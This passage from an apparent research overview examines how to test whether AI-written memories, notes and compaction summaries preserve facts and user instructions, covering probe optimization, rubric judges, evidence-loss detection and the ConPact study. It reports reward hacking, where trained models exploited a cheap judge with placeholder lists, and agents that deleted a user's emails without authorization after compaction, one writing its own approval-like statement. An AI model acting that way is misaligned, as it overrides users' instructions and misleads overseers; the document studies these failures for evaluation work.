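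EPC's memories scored only 0.04 below the original evidence, but they left out many details. Yu and colleagues searched the memories for the names, dates and numbers in the right answers, and found 70% of them in EPC's memories and 55% in the plain summaries. One likely reason the score fell so little is that the readers gave no matching answer to 47% of the questions even when they had the evidence, so losing the facts behind those questions didn't lower the score. The search also makes errors, because it counts only exact matches. Some LongMemEval answers, such as the number of days between two events, have to be calculated and may never have appeared in the conversation.

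### Why the predicted questions helped with others

EPC did better than the plain summary on unseen questions, although the 100-fact example implies that a note written for one set of questions will do worse on the rest. An example from Yu and colleagues suggests why. When a user said she planned to move to Seattle around mid-March, the plain summary recorded that the user had discussed relocation plans, while EPC stored "Moving to Seattle around mid-March". The two notes are about the same length, but only EPC's includes the date. The 100-fact example assumes that a note of a given length holds a fixed number of facts, so it doesn't account for replacing a vague sentence with a specific one.

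Yu and colleagues also separated the effect of greater density from the effect of the questions. EPC calls the language model twice per session and the plain summary only once, so they added a version that used a second call to replace vague references with specific facts, without predicting any questions. With GPT-5.2 as the reader, the complete-memory score was 0.46 for the single-call summary, 0.48 for the two-call summary and 0.51 for EPC. Greater density therefore accounts for some of the improvement, and the questions seem to account for the rest. The questions also have to be good, since with random ones the score was only 0.01 above the plain summary's.

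EPC's advantage depended heavily on how much space the memory had.

| Memory size (tokens) | Plain summary | EPC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 20,000 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

As with CapRL++'s captions, a generous length limit leaves the writer few hard choices and can make two very different writers look alike, so a tester should use the length the note will have in practice. Displacement should also be most harmful at the tightest limit, so EPC's largest gain occurring there suggests that its predicted questions covered much of what LongMemEval tests.

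### Did unanticipated questions suffer?

Yu and colleagues examined this by comparing the two sets of questions. They represented each question as a vector, measured how similar each LongMemEval question was to the closest question EPC had generated, and split the benchmark at the median. In the more similar half, EPC beat the plain summary by 0.10. In the less similar half, it still won by 0.04. (The halves average 0.07, although the overall gain was 0.05, and Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

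The gain shrank when the questions were less expected, but it did not become a net loss. This is evidence against assuming that any note written for questions must be worse for everything else. Yu and colleagues suggest that predicting questions makes the writer keep more names, dates and preferences, including some that none of the predicted questions mention.

However, the split is a mild test. EPC generates about 250 questions for a conversation of 50 sessions, and a median split puts half of the benchmark's questions in the "less similar" group no matter how well EPC predicted them. Many questions in that group may be about a fact that EPC had also asked about in other words. LongMemEval marks the evidence for its questions, so a stricter test could use only those whose evidence EPC had not selected for any of its own questions. EPC would probably do badly on them, since its memory contains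 little except the evidence it selected, but how much that matters depends on how many such questions users would ask.

The two sets may also cover similar kinds of fact. EPC's instructions call for questions about names, dates, numbers, preferences, plans, changes over time, decisions and negations. LongMemEval's six question types include preferences, reasoning about time and updated knowledge, according to *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The instructions for the plain summary named much the same kinds of fact, so naming them can't by itself explain EPC's advantage. But neither set would show much about whether a note kept, say, the reasons a user gave for a decision.

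Results on a second benchmark, LoCoMo, fit this reading. EPC's advantage there was 0.06 on factual questions but only 0.02 on questions that required inference or were designed to mislead the reader. Yu and colleagues do not report how well EPC's own questions can be answered from the memories, so it is unknown how much a score on those questions would have overstated the memories' quality.

### Losses that develop during training

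Over hundreds of training steps, a model can improve for a while and then get worse. Two studies followed such changes closely. Both trained models to answer mostly medical questions rather than write notes, but their reward works much like a probe score. A judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

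In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026; not the CapRL++ team) trained a model with 8 billion parameters, using rewards from a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, the model also answered 1,000 other medical prompts with criteria written by physicians, and both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. At first both scores rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

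Both judges used the same criteria, none of which had appeared in training. The training judge's scores for the answers rose during a period when the stronger judge's scores fell. For notes, new questions may therefore not be enough if the model that supplied the training reward also grades the test.

Yang and colleagues measured exploitation of a judge, not omission from notes. The late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which the training judge accepted as meeting the criteria. The stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises, but a bias that changes with the style of the answers could.

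Their remedy, *rubric dropout*, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one easy criterion then earns reward only on the steps that include that criterion. With about half the criteria removed at each step, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% on the medical task, compared with 28.2% without dropout, and 57.4% on science, compared with 50.4%. Peak scores hardly changed and scores still fell afterwards, so dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On the medical task, removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. Nearly all these results come from a single training run per setting.

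Dropout would not protect unprobed facts in a note. If the optimizer draws ten probes from the same set of 20 in each round, a note with all 20 answers still always scores 100%, and other facts still add nothing to the score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to the problem of omission because it changes the criteria and keeps the judge the same. It describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria written for each individual case, the kind used in training. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on held-out criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right. The difference therefore comes from what the criteria measure.

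The paper attributes the problem to the way the reward adds up criteria. A reminder to drink enough water can raise the reward as much as the correct decision to send someone to hospital, and it is much easier to write. The researchers showed this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one extra checklist item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

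A tester can use the same method on notes by deleting an important fact, recomputing the probe score and checking whether it changes. The tester has to know which facts matter but doesn't need held-out questions, and the check can reveal a gap in the probes before training starts.

The medical answers improved most when an answer got credit for a group of criteria only if it met all of them. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9 without changing the wording of the criteria, and a version with rewritten groups reached 36.8. In a clinical note, a group might be a drug, its dose and the date to stop taking it. A writer would then get no credit for the drug's name alone, but grouping doesn't help with a fact that is in no group.

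Not all of the drop in the physicians' score reflects missing advice. The trained model's answers were about four times as long, and in one of them the instruction to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters. Advice can fail a criterion because it is buried in a long answer, but this is less likely in a short note. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1. The effect also depends on the subject, since the same kind of training improved the corresponding score for creative writing.

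The two studies also suggest testing repeatedly during training. In the dropout study, the stronger judge's score kept rising until about step 240. In a repeat of the other study's medical training, the score on the physicians' criteria had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50. Testing only at the end would have revealed the damage in both cases, but not when it began.

### Choosing who writes the new questions

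A reviewer who checks questions one at a time can approve nearly all of them and still miss what the set leaves out. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions about long documents and asked three people to assess 450 of them. The assessors judged that 91.67% of the questions asked for key information and that 98% could be answered from the document. But only 60% of the question sets covered all the key aspects that a summary should address.

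Nguyen and colleagues also used the questions to improve summaries. Their system prompts a model to revise a summary using the questions that couldn't be answered from it. For patent summaries that started with low coverage, the share of answerable questions rose from 0.43 to 0.79. The same system scored the revisions, and it runs with almost no randomness, so its questions probably covered much the same facts before and after. That makes the improvement a gain in S, the retention of probed facts. Nobody rated the revised summaries by hand.

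As in Arumae and Liu's work, more questions from the same generator did not reliably help. Nguyen and colleagues' coverage score agreed best with human ratings when the model wrote three to six questions for scientific papers and nine to fifteen for news articles. The scientific test covered 17 papers, so these numbers are rough.

A different generator is more likely to find what the first one missed, but the two may still share gaps because language models learn from similar text. Both may often ask about names and dates and rarely about exceptions or things that did not happen. Suppose that neither generator ever asks about 30 of the 80 unprobed facts, and that the optimized note keeps ten unprobed facts, all from the other 50. The held-out score is then 20% (10 of 50) instead of the true 12.5% (10 of 80), and it doesn't show that the note omits all 30 facts that neither generator asks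 about.

A tester can check whether the two generators favour the same kinds of fact by counting how many facts both picked. If each picked 20 of the 100 facts independently, they would share about four (20 × 20 / 100). If they share twelve, they probably have similar preferences. This check can't reveal facts that both ignore, so at least some questions should come from people with other reasons for asking, such as a nurse who will take over from the writer of a clinical note, or from a log of users' actual questions. The tester can also require a question from every part of the source, including the parts that look dull. Whoever writes the questions should work from the source alone, because a person who has read the note will tend to ask about what it contains.

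The set should also include enough questions of each type to score each type separately, because an average can rise while scores on some types fall. He and colleagues trained a model to answer questions from a memory, using 152 questions from LoCoMo, and then tested it on LongMemEval. Its average score rose from 0.141 to 0.147, but its score fell from 0.194 to 0.182 on reasoning about time and from 0.190 to 0.169 on preferences. Training on 60 LongMemEval questions instead gave the best score on reasoning about time, 0.202. Some types had as few as 20 test questions, and He and colleagues claim only that the results indicate a direction. They also trained the model that reads the memory, not the one that writes it.

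Preparing the memory can discard information before any training begins. He and colleagues removed assistant messages of more than 40 words because most were generic advice. This halved the memory and raised the average score during training by 22%. The filter may well have been worthwhile for questions about the user, but one of LongMemEval's six question types concerns what the assistant said, and they do not report how the filter affected it.

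### Removing questions that overlap

A held-out question that repeats an old probe in new words measures S again. Suppose that a quarter of the supposedly new questions in the 100-fact example are such repeats. The optimized note then scores

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 12.5% ≈ 34%,

which is higher than the unoptimized note's 30%. A modest amount of overlap has turned a large loss into an apparent gain.

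Yang and colleagues ran into the same problem with their criteria. One medical rubric included several slightly different versions of a requirement to state the age at which an elbow injury is most common. If a requirement appears twice and dropout removes each copy half the time, both copies are removed only a quarter of the time, so the model can usually still get the reward. They grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the subject and the size of the model.

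Their experience also shows that a filter can remove too much. With a slightly looser similarity threshold, the groups often combined criteria that shared a broad topic but required different things. A filter like that could discard a new question about a drug's side effects because an old question was about its dose. It is safer to remove a new question only if the fact that answers it also answers an old one.

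### Comparing notes of equal length

A held-out score of 12.5% may mean that the note lost a lot or that the questions are hard. The natural comparison is with an unoptimized note of the same length, written by the same model without access to the questions. In the 100-fact example, the unoptimized note scores 30% and the optimized note 12.5%, so optimization lowered the score on unprobed facts by 17.5 points. EPC's comparison with the plain summary has this form.

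The optimized and unoptimized notes have to be the same length because a reader can answer more questions of every kind from a longer note. Suppose an optimized note has room for 60 facts and holds the 20 probed facts and 40 of the other 80. It scores 50% on the unprobed facts, while an unoptimized note with 60 facts would score 60%. Comparing it with a 30-fact unoptimized note, which would score 30%, would make this loss look like an improvement. Running the test with the original evidence instead of a note shows which questions the reader can't answer anyway, and running it with an empty note shows how many it can guess.

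### How a held-out set wears out

A question set is held out only until someone uses it to choose between versions of a note. Each time a team keeps the version that scores better on the held-out questions, those questions help select the note, just as the old probes did.

In the 100-fact example, choosing a note by its held-out score can quickly make that score misleading. A tester sets aside questions on 20 of the 80 unprobed facts, and the team produces 20 candidate notes, each with all the probed facts and a random ten of the others. On average, a candidate contains 2.5 of the 20 held-out facts, a score of 12.5%. The best of the 20 candidates contains about five on average, so the team chooses it and reports 25%, double the typical score. But that leaves room for only about five of the other 60 unprobed facts, so the chosen note covers about 8% of them, slightly less than the 12.5% a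 typical candidate covers.

Frequent tests during training create the same temptation. Yang and colleagues tested each model 30 times in 600 steps, and partly avoided the problem by comparing average scores over a fixed period instead of each model's best score. They also tried five dropout rates on the medical task, with one run each, and a rate of about 50% did best. Some of its advantage over the neighbouring rates could be luck.

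A simple precaution is to keep two sets of questions. The team can use the first as often as it likes, though its score will gradually become too optimistic, and save the second for a single test after choosing the final note or writer. If the result is disappointing and the team resumes work, it needs new questions for the next final test. A generator can produce these easily, but the tester still has to check that they don't cover the same facts as before.

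## Right answers that survive the loss of their evidence

A question about a fact that a note dropped can fail to reveal the loss, because the reader model may know or guess the answer. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a US travel guide that says "Drive on the right". A program shortens the guide and cuts that sentence. A model that reads the shortened guide still answers that cars drive on the right, because that is its default, so a check that compares its answers before and after the shortening finds no problem. Another model, whose default is the left, then reads the shortened guide and gets the question wrong, though it would have answered correctly with the full guide.

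Lei and Liu call this *silent evidence loss* and define it for a particular reader and question. Let O be the original text, X the shortened text, and E the text in O that was identified as supporting the answer. Silent evidence loss occurs when X lacks some of E but the reader gives the same complete answer from X as from O. The answer doesn't have to be correct, and X may still contain enough to work it out, since text outside E may also support it.

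In the 100-fact example, the probe score correctly measured S, the retention of probed facts, but did not measure retention of the other 80. Here the score can also be wrong about S. A note might contain only 15 of the 20 probed facts and still score 100%.

### How often answers survive

Lei and Liu tested four open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Most of their questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two datasets with questions that require facts from several passages and labels that identify the supporting sentences. In their development data, they deleted a supporting sentence and, separately, an equally long sentence that wasn't evidence. In 63–78% of these pairs, neither deletion changed the model's answer.

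Some of those answers were wrong from the start, so this figure doesn't measure how much a probe score overstates retention. A third dataset, MuSiQue, gives a better idea because it pairs each answerable text with a version that lacks the information needed to answer. When a model answered correctly from the answerable text, it gave the same answer from the unanswerable one 18–22% of the time.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, found a larger effect when they removed one retrieved passage, usually one the model had cited. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 69% to 48%, and the much smaller Qwen-3 8B's fell from 58.5% to 28.5%. The stronger model therefore kept about 70% of its score and the weaker one about half. If this holds generally, using a stronger model to answer the questions makes a probe score less sensitive to omissions, but the comparison covers only 100 questions for one model and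 200 for the other.

Models get only some of these answers from memory. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the text they received was insufficient. Prior knowledge explained many of these answers. In other cases the question had only two possible answers, or the text contained part of the information and the model inferred the rest. Lei and Liu examined 751 unchanged answers where the deletion had removed the only mention of the answer or of a linking name needed to reach it. Without any text, the models answered only 87 of these questions correctly, so simple recall explains few of the unchanged answers.

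An answer can also stay correct because a second piece of evidence supports it. Jain and Vedam took 51 questions with at least two supporting passages and removed the passages separately and together. In about 14% of cases, removing either passage alone didn't change the answer, but removing both made it wrong. An agent that repeatedly compacts its history could lose one such passage without any change in its score, then fail when a later compaction drops the other.

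### Two deletions of equal length

Removing more text usually changes a model's output more, so a detector could appear to find lost evidence when it only measures the amount of missing text. To prevent this, Lei and Liu built SEL-Pairs, a set of matched edits. For each question in their main test, one edit deletes a supporting sentence, and the other deletes a non-evidence sentence with exactly the same number of tokens from the same paragraph. A detector earns full credit for giving the evidence deletion the higher score and half credit for a tie, so one that responds only to length would score 50%.

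One question is whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. The evidence deletion removes the statement that Lang was born in Oehringen, Germany, while the control deletion removes one about an expedition he led until the First World War. The model answers "No" with all three versions of the text. It could easily guess that answer, since two people chosen at random were probably born in different places.

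The main test used 2,414 new questions and produced 4,459 pairs across the four readers. Lei and Liu finalized the texts, the code and the two main comparisons before running any model on the texts.

### Comparing the answers a model does not give

Before a model writes the first word of its answer, it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. SELD, short for Silent Evidence Loss Detector, compares the scores from the original text with those from the edited one. If z_O and z_X are the two lists of scores, then

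SELD(X) = 1 − ρ(z_X, z_O),

where ρ is their correlation. The result is 0 if the scores follow the same pattern and rises as the patterns diverge. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying all of them by the same positive number doesn't change it, so SELD ignores a uniform change in the model's confidence.

Suppose the vocabulary had only four words.

| | "right" | "left" | "both" | "neither" |
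|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the original text | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Score after the deletion | 12 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The probability of "right" is above 99.9% in both rows. But the other scores are swapped, so the correlation falls to 0.90 and SELD is 0.10. A check based mainly on probable answers would show almost no difference.

Lei and Liu compared SELD with two such checks. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between two probability distributions and gives most weight to the likely words. The answer-likelihood drop measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. The table also includes a program that only rates how relevant the deleted sentence is to the question, without using the reader's output. All the figures are for pairs in which neither deletion changed the answer.

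| Method | Evidence deletion ranked higher |
|---|---|
| SELD | 82.7% |
| Relevance of the deleted sentence | 75.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 70.3% |
| Answer-likelihood drop | 53.9% |

The answer-likelihood drop did little better than chance. SELD did 12.4 points better than Jensen–Shannon divergence, and its advantage held for each of the four readers. Ignoring the 1,000 most likely tokens left SELD's pass rate almost unchanged, so most of the signal doesn't depend on them.

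SELD's advantage looks smaller next to the result of the relevance program, which beat Jensen–Shannon divergence without using the reader. So much of the task is recognizing which sentence bears on the question. SELD still scored seven points higher than the relevance program, but it made many errors, and in 528 of the pairs with unchanged answers it scored the evidence deletion no higher than the control.

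### Limits on ordinary compressed texts

Real compressors seldom delete just one sentence, so Lei and Liu also edited outputs of LLMLingua-2, which shortens text by dropping words throughout. They took outputs half the length of the original text and made two versions of each. They removed all the supporting words the compressor had kept from one version, and the same number of other words from the second. They then added back different words to both until the lengths matched. SELD ranked the version without evidence higher in 83.2% of cases, compared with 74.4% for Jensen–Shannon divergence. But they could match the lengths for only 3,702 of 9,656 combinations of question and reader, so the result covers a selected group.

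Results were much weaker on unedited outputs, which differ in both length and content. Lei and Liu looked for clear cases, where the answer was unchanged and the output kept either at least 90% or at most 10% of the supporting text. Only 6 of 48 combinations of reader, dataset and compressor setting had enough of both kinds. SELD did better than Jensen–Shannon divergence in all six, but its accuracy ranged from 62 to 94, where 50 is chance. They also asked a larger, 32-billion-parameter model whether the remaining text was sufficient. It beat SELD in 8 of 23 comparisons and lost in 4, and the other 11 were undecided.

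When Lei and Liu instead compared outputs by how much supporting text each had kept, SELD had no advantage over rival scores. Among outputs that had lost similar amounts of text overall, all the scores ordered pairs at close to the chance rate. SELD was also no better than Jensen–Shannon divergence at choosing the best of four compressed versions. Answers from the chosen versions scored 50.8 with SELD and 51.0 with the divergence for word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 43.3 for a random choice. SELD can therefore often identify which of two matched edits removed evidence, but it has not been shown to grade ordinary notes reliably.

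It also needs access to the reader's scores for every token, which many commercial services don't provide. If an answer changes, comparing the answers directly is a far better check.

A more basic limit is that SELD needs both the source and a question. In the Lang example, it gave a low score to the deletion of his expedition, as it should when the question is about birthplaces. But someone who later asks about the expedition will still find it missing. With the 20 old probes, SELD can check only the evidence behind those 20 answers, so it cannot find omissions those probes don't cover. To find them, the tester still needs new questions or a test of how well the note helps a model predict the source.

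### Correcting a score for guessing

A tester who sees only the reader's answers can still correct the probe score for guessing. Let g be the rate at which the reader answers correctly without the relevant fact. The reader gets the share S right from facts in the note and a further (1 − S)g by other means, so

score = S + (1 − S)g, which gives S = (score − g) / (1 − g).

If the score is 85% and g is 40%, then S is 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%. Out of 100 probed facts, the note contains 75. The reader correctly guesses the answers to 10 of the other 25, which brings the score to 85%.

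The formula assumes that the reader always answers correctly when the note contains the fact, and that the facts the note dropped are as easy to guess as those used to measure g. The first part is easy to relax. If the reader gets only a share h right when it has the evidence, then

S = (score − g) / (h − g).

This also shows when a question set is useless. On Arumae and Liu's root-word questions, for example, their reader did almost as well with no text as with the full article. When h and g are that close, random variation could hide any real difference between notes.

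The tester has to measure g separately for each reader. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark for models that search the web, with all search tools removed. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4. If two readers with those guessing rates both scored 85% with a note, the formula would give a retention of 73% for the first and 81% for the second.

Testing with an empty note is the simplest way to measure g, but it can underestimate g because a real note that lacks the relevant fact still contains clues. In Jain and Vedam's study, Qwen-3 8B got 22% of questions right with no passages and 28.5% with only one missing. Joren and colleagues also found that a model could answer correctly from insufficient text, even after they excluded questions it could answer with no text. Deleting only the relevant fact from the source and asking the question again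 gives a closer estimate.

Optimization can break the second part of the assumption. Suppose the reader already knows 40 of 100 probed facts, and training rewards the writer for the reader's right answers. The writer can drop those 40 facts and the reader can still score 100%. The corrected score is also 100%, although the note contains only 60% of the facts. The formula treats the missing facts as a random sample, but training has led the writer to omit the ones this reader already knows.

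### Trying another reader

In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) trained a summarizer based on how much its summaries improved another language model's performance. By design, it can leave out information that model doesn't need, and it can return an empty summary when the documents add nothing. This saves space but ties the summary to one model's knowledge.

Xu and colleagues trained the summarizer with GPT-2, a small model, then tried the summaries with other models. They measured how well three models predicted text using perplexity, a score where lower is better.

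| Reader | No documents | Summary | One full document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37.84 | 33.64 | 32.90 |
| GPT2-XL | 19.89 | 18.09 | 17.86 |
| GPT-J | 11.44 | 10.66 | 10.57 |

Each model improved 85% to 90% as much with the summaries as with a full document, so there is no sign that the summaries suited only GPT-2. But the two new reader models were larger and probably had most of GPT-2's knowledge. A reader model with less knowledge than the one used in training would be a harder test.

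Lei and Liu found mixed evidence that a second model can reveal losses that the first doesn't. They took texts whose supporting sentences had been deleted without changing one model's answer, and gave them to a model from a different family. In 6 of 10 pairings, deleting the evidence changed the second model's answers more often than the control did, but they could establish a drop in its accuracy in only 1 of 10. A changed answer can be wrong both before and after, so it doesn't always mean that the loss did harm. They made this comparison after seeing the main results. A second model can reveal some losses, but two models that know the same fact will both answer correctly even when the text omits it.

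Readers with little factual knowledge would avoid much of this problem. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymized text so that they learn few facts. With no supporting text, a 3-billion-parameter version correctly answered 3.8% of one set of factual questions, compared with 40.3% for a similar model trained on ordinary text. For these questions, g would be close to zero. Such a reader could still guess on yes-or-no questions or use clues in the note.

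### Removing guessable questions

Benchmark designers often discard questions that models can answer without the source. For *GACC-Bench*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave each question to four models and removed it if any answered correctly. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, removes a question only if at least two of three models get it right. That rule removed 190 of 1,604 questions, or 11.8%. It can leave in a question that one model can answer without the source, which matters if that model is later the reader.

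Filtering makes a test score easier to interpret. But if the remaining questions are also used to train the writer, as they were in CapRL, the writer gets no reward for including well-known facts that most models could supply from memory. Those facts may then be missing from the note when someone needs it as a record of what the source established.

Another precaution is to let the reader decline to answer. In *MEMORA* (2026), which tests memory of actions in first-person videos, each question has four substantive options and a fifth for "information not available". On some questions, the fifth is correct because the memory contains no evidence for the others. The fifth option discourages guessing only if the reader can recognize that the evidence is missing. A model with high confidence in its default answer may still choose that answer.

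Changing the facts in the source separates memory from evidence more directly. If the travel guide says that cars in an invented country drive on the left, a model can't know this from its training, though it could still guess correctly half the time. *When Less is More* (2026) describes a version of this test that uses false statements about real subjects, such as Einstein having been born in France. A model compresses the text, and a question then tests whether the result supports the source's claim or the real-world fact. Larger compressors were not consistently more faithful to the source, and some were more likely to replace its claims with what they had learned in training.

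False statements about real subjects can also make a good note look bad. *CMI-Mem* (2026) gives the example of a memory containing the planted claim that Theodor Herzl spoke French. Because the claim conflicts with its training data, the model that reads the memory can answer "German" instead. The test then counts an error even though the memory kept the claim. Searching the memory for the claim would show that it was still there.

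## Planting known instructions to see whether compaction keeps them

The planted claim about Theodor Herzl was easier to check than an ordinary fact in a conversation because the tester knew exactly what to look for in the memory. The same method works for other content. A tester adds a known item to the source, lets the writer produce its note, and checks whether the note still contains the item. The tester has to choose what to plant, but can choose things that the usual questions never cover.

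In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted *side constraints*, which are a user's instructions about how an agent should work, to test whether compaction keeps them. For example, a user might ask an agent to email Sarah that they'll be late, and add that from now on it must show them every draft before sending. If compaction drops the second instruction, the agent still has the same goal but may send the email without showing the user a draft. The constraint also applies to later emails until the user changes or withdraws it.

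### Why a summary may drop them

A compaction prompt usually asks for whatever the next stretch of work needs. The default prompt for Anthropic's models, reproduced in AWS's documentation page *Compaction*, asks for a summary that provides continuity so the model can keep making progress on the task. An agent can keep sorting emails even if the summary omits the instruction not to delete any. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a summarizing model keeps what it needs to continue, but it needs the constraints only to continue correctly.

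Wang and colleagues prompted existing models to write summaries that would let a task continue. The instructions lost from those summaries show that a narrow idea of usefulness can cause omissions without probe optimization. The losses aren't evidence of probe optimization, because the paper doesn't show that anyone trained the models on probes or picked the summaries by a probe score.

The wording of the prompt is only part of the explanation. Pi, one of the prompts in the study, has a section for constraints and preferences, but its summaries still lost most of the planted constraints in many tests. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the prompt of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, also asks for constraints and preferences.

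### The inbox experiment

The study grew out of an accident in February 2026. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, had asked the open-source assistant OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent started deleting emails. Simon Willison's weblog quotes her explanation: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

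Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and an inbox of 460 emails. They asked the agent to go through all the emails and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The agent had a working delete tool, and the instruction was the only restriction on using it. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarized it with the Pi prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never authorized a deletion.

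| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lacked the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary included it (8%). This is weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would provide, because Wang and colleagues continued each of 20 runs five times, with five different phrases. The 25 sessions with the constraint come from only five summaries.

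The before-and-after comparison isn't quite a clean test of compaction either. An agent that has read most of an inbox may be more inclined to start deleting, with or without a summary, and the experiment didn't include agents that continued past 100,000 tokens with their full history. The third row is better evidence because those sessions started from the same summaries and inbox, and differed only in that the user's first message repeated the constraint. Repeating it more than halved the violations, so its omission from the summaries mattered.

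But 13 sessions still went wrong. In one, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. Finding the constraint in a note therefore doesn't show that the agent will obey it.

### The ConPact suite

The inbox test covers one instruction and one compactor, so Wang and colleagues built a larger set of tests, ConPact, with 15 constraints of five types.

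| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent does | Draft emails, but don't send them |
| Information | What it reveals or passes to tools | Never include the user's name |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web first |
| Preference | Which of several valid answers it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

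The 15 constraints were planted in histories of about 100,000 tokens from three settings. The chat histories each join about 128 real ChatGPT conversations end to end and contain 257 user messages on average. The tool-use histories each join about seven agent runs and contain nine user messages. In the research histories, a user asks one question and an agent works on it alone. Each setting had 50 histories, so each compactor faced 750 tests per setting.

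The constraint appeared in the first, middle, or last user message, or in several at once. It opened with "This is an important constraint:", "For the rest of this session", both, or neither. The main results place it in the first message and open with "For the rest of this session".

GPT-5.4 then judged whether a reader of each summary could still recover the constraint as a standing instruction, counting paraphrases but not vaguely related remarks. As a check, a person labelled 50 summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts, and all 50 labels matched. A second model's verdicts matched GPT-5.4's in 98.5% of 1,985 cases.

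A separate test measured behaviour. After the summary, a model got a question with two possible answers, only one of which obeyed the constraint. For the metric rule, the question was how tall Mount Everest is, and the options were 8,849 meters and 29,032 feet.

### How much survived

The compactors kept 17% of the planted constraints on average. This is the mean of 24 results, from eight compactors in three settings, which range from 0% to 98%. One compactor keeps only the last five turns, so it could not keep an instruction from the first message. LLMLingua-2, held to 500 tokens, kept none. GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 50% over two prompts, and without it the overall mean falls to 6%. The 17% average therefore reflects the choice of compactors more than what a user should expect from a particular product.

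| Compactor and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini worked on longer histories, of 220,000 tokens, and did fewer tests, so its rows don't compare exactly with the others.

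Pi's section for constraints seems to help in the first two settings but to have no effect, or a harmful one, in chat. The chat histories may partly explain this. A summarizer given a rule about bullet points followed by more than a hundred other conversations could reasonably treat the rule as expired. Still, when Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the Anthropic prompt asking for every session-level constraint, retention in chat rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another open model. The models could therefore recognize many of these constraints when the prompt asked for them. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends writing your own prompt if the default summary drops something a later turn needs, but the user has to notice the omission first.

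Retention also fell as the history grew. In the tool-use setting, it reached about 90% with histories of 10,000 tokens. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, it was 59% at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. The summaries were about the same length in both cases (616 and 631 tokens), and another sentence would have fitted easily.

A constraint's position explains part of this. At 100,000 tokens, the same compactor kept 36% of the constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Halving the history raised retention by 23 points for the first message but only one point for the last. If the summary were too crowded, a shorter history should have helped the last position too. Wang and colleagues think the cause is distance from the request to summarize, which comes at the end. This is a problem for users, who often set out their rules at the start.

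Users can make compaction a little more likely to keep a constraint. Repeating the constraint in up to about ten messages helped noticeably, and the benefit levelled off by 30 messages. With the Pi prompt in the tool-use setting, either opening phrase raised retention from 24% to 36–38%, and using both did no better.

For a more natural test, Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (bug reports and requests for software changes), along with the runs of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, far more than it did of the planted constraints, because the agents sometimes repeated a constraint while working. Losing these constraints also did less damage. LLMLingua-2 kept 0.8% of them, but a model that read its output still chose the compliant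 answer 80% of the time. Perhaps the rest of the history made the right choice clear, or the model would have made it anyway.

### Effective retention

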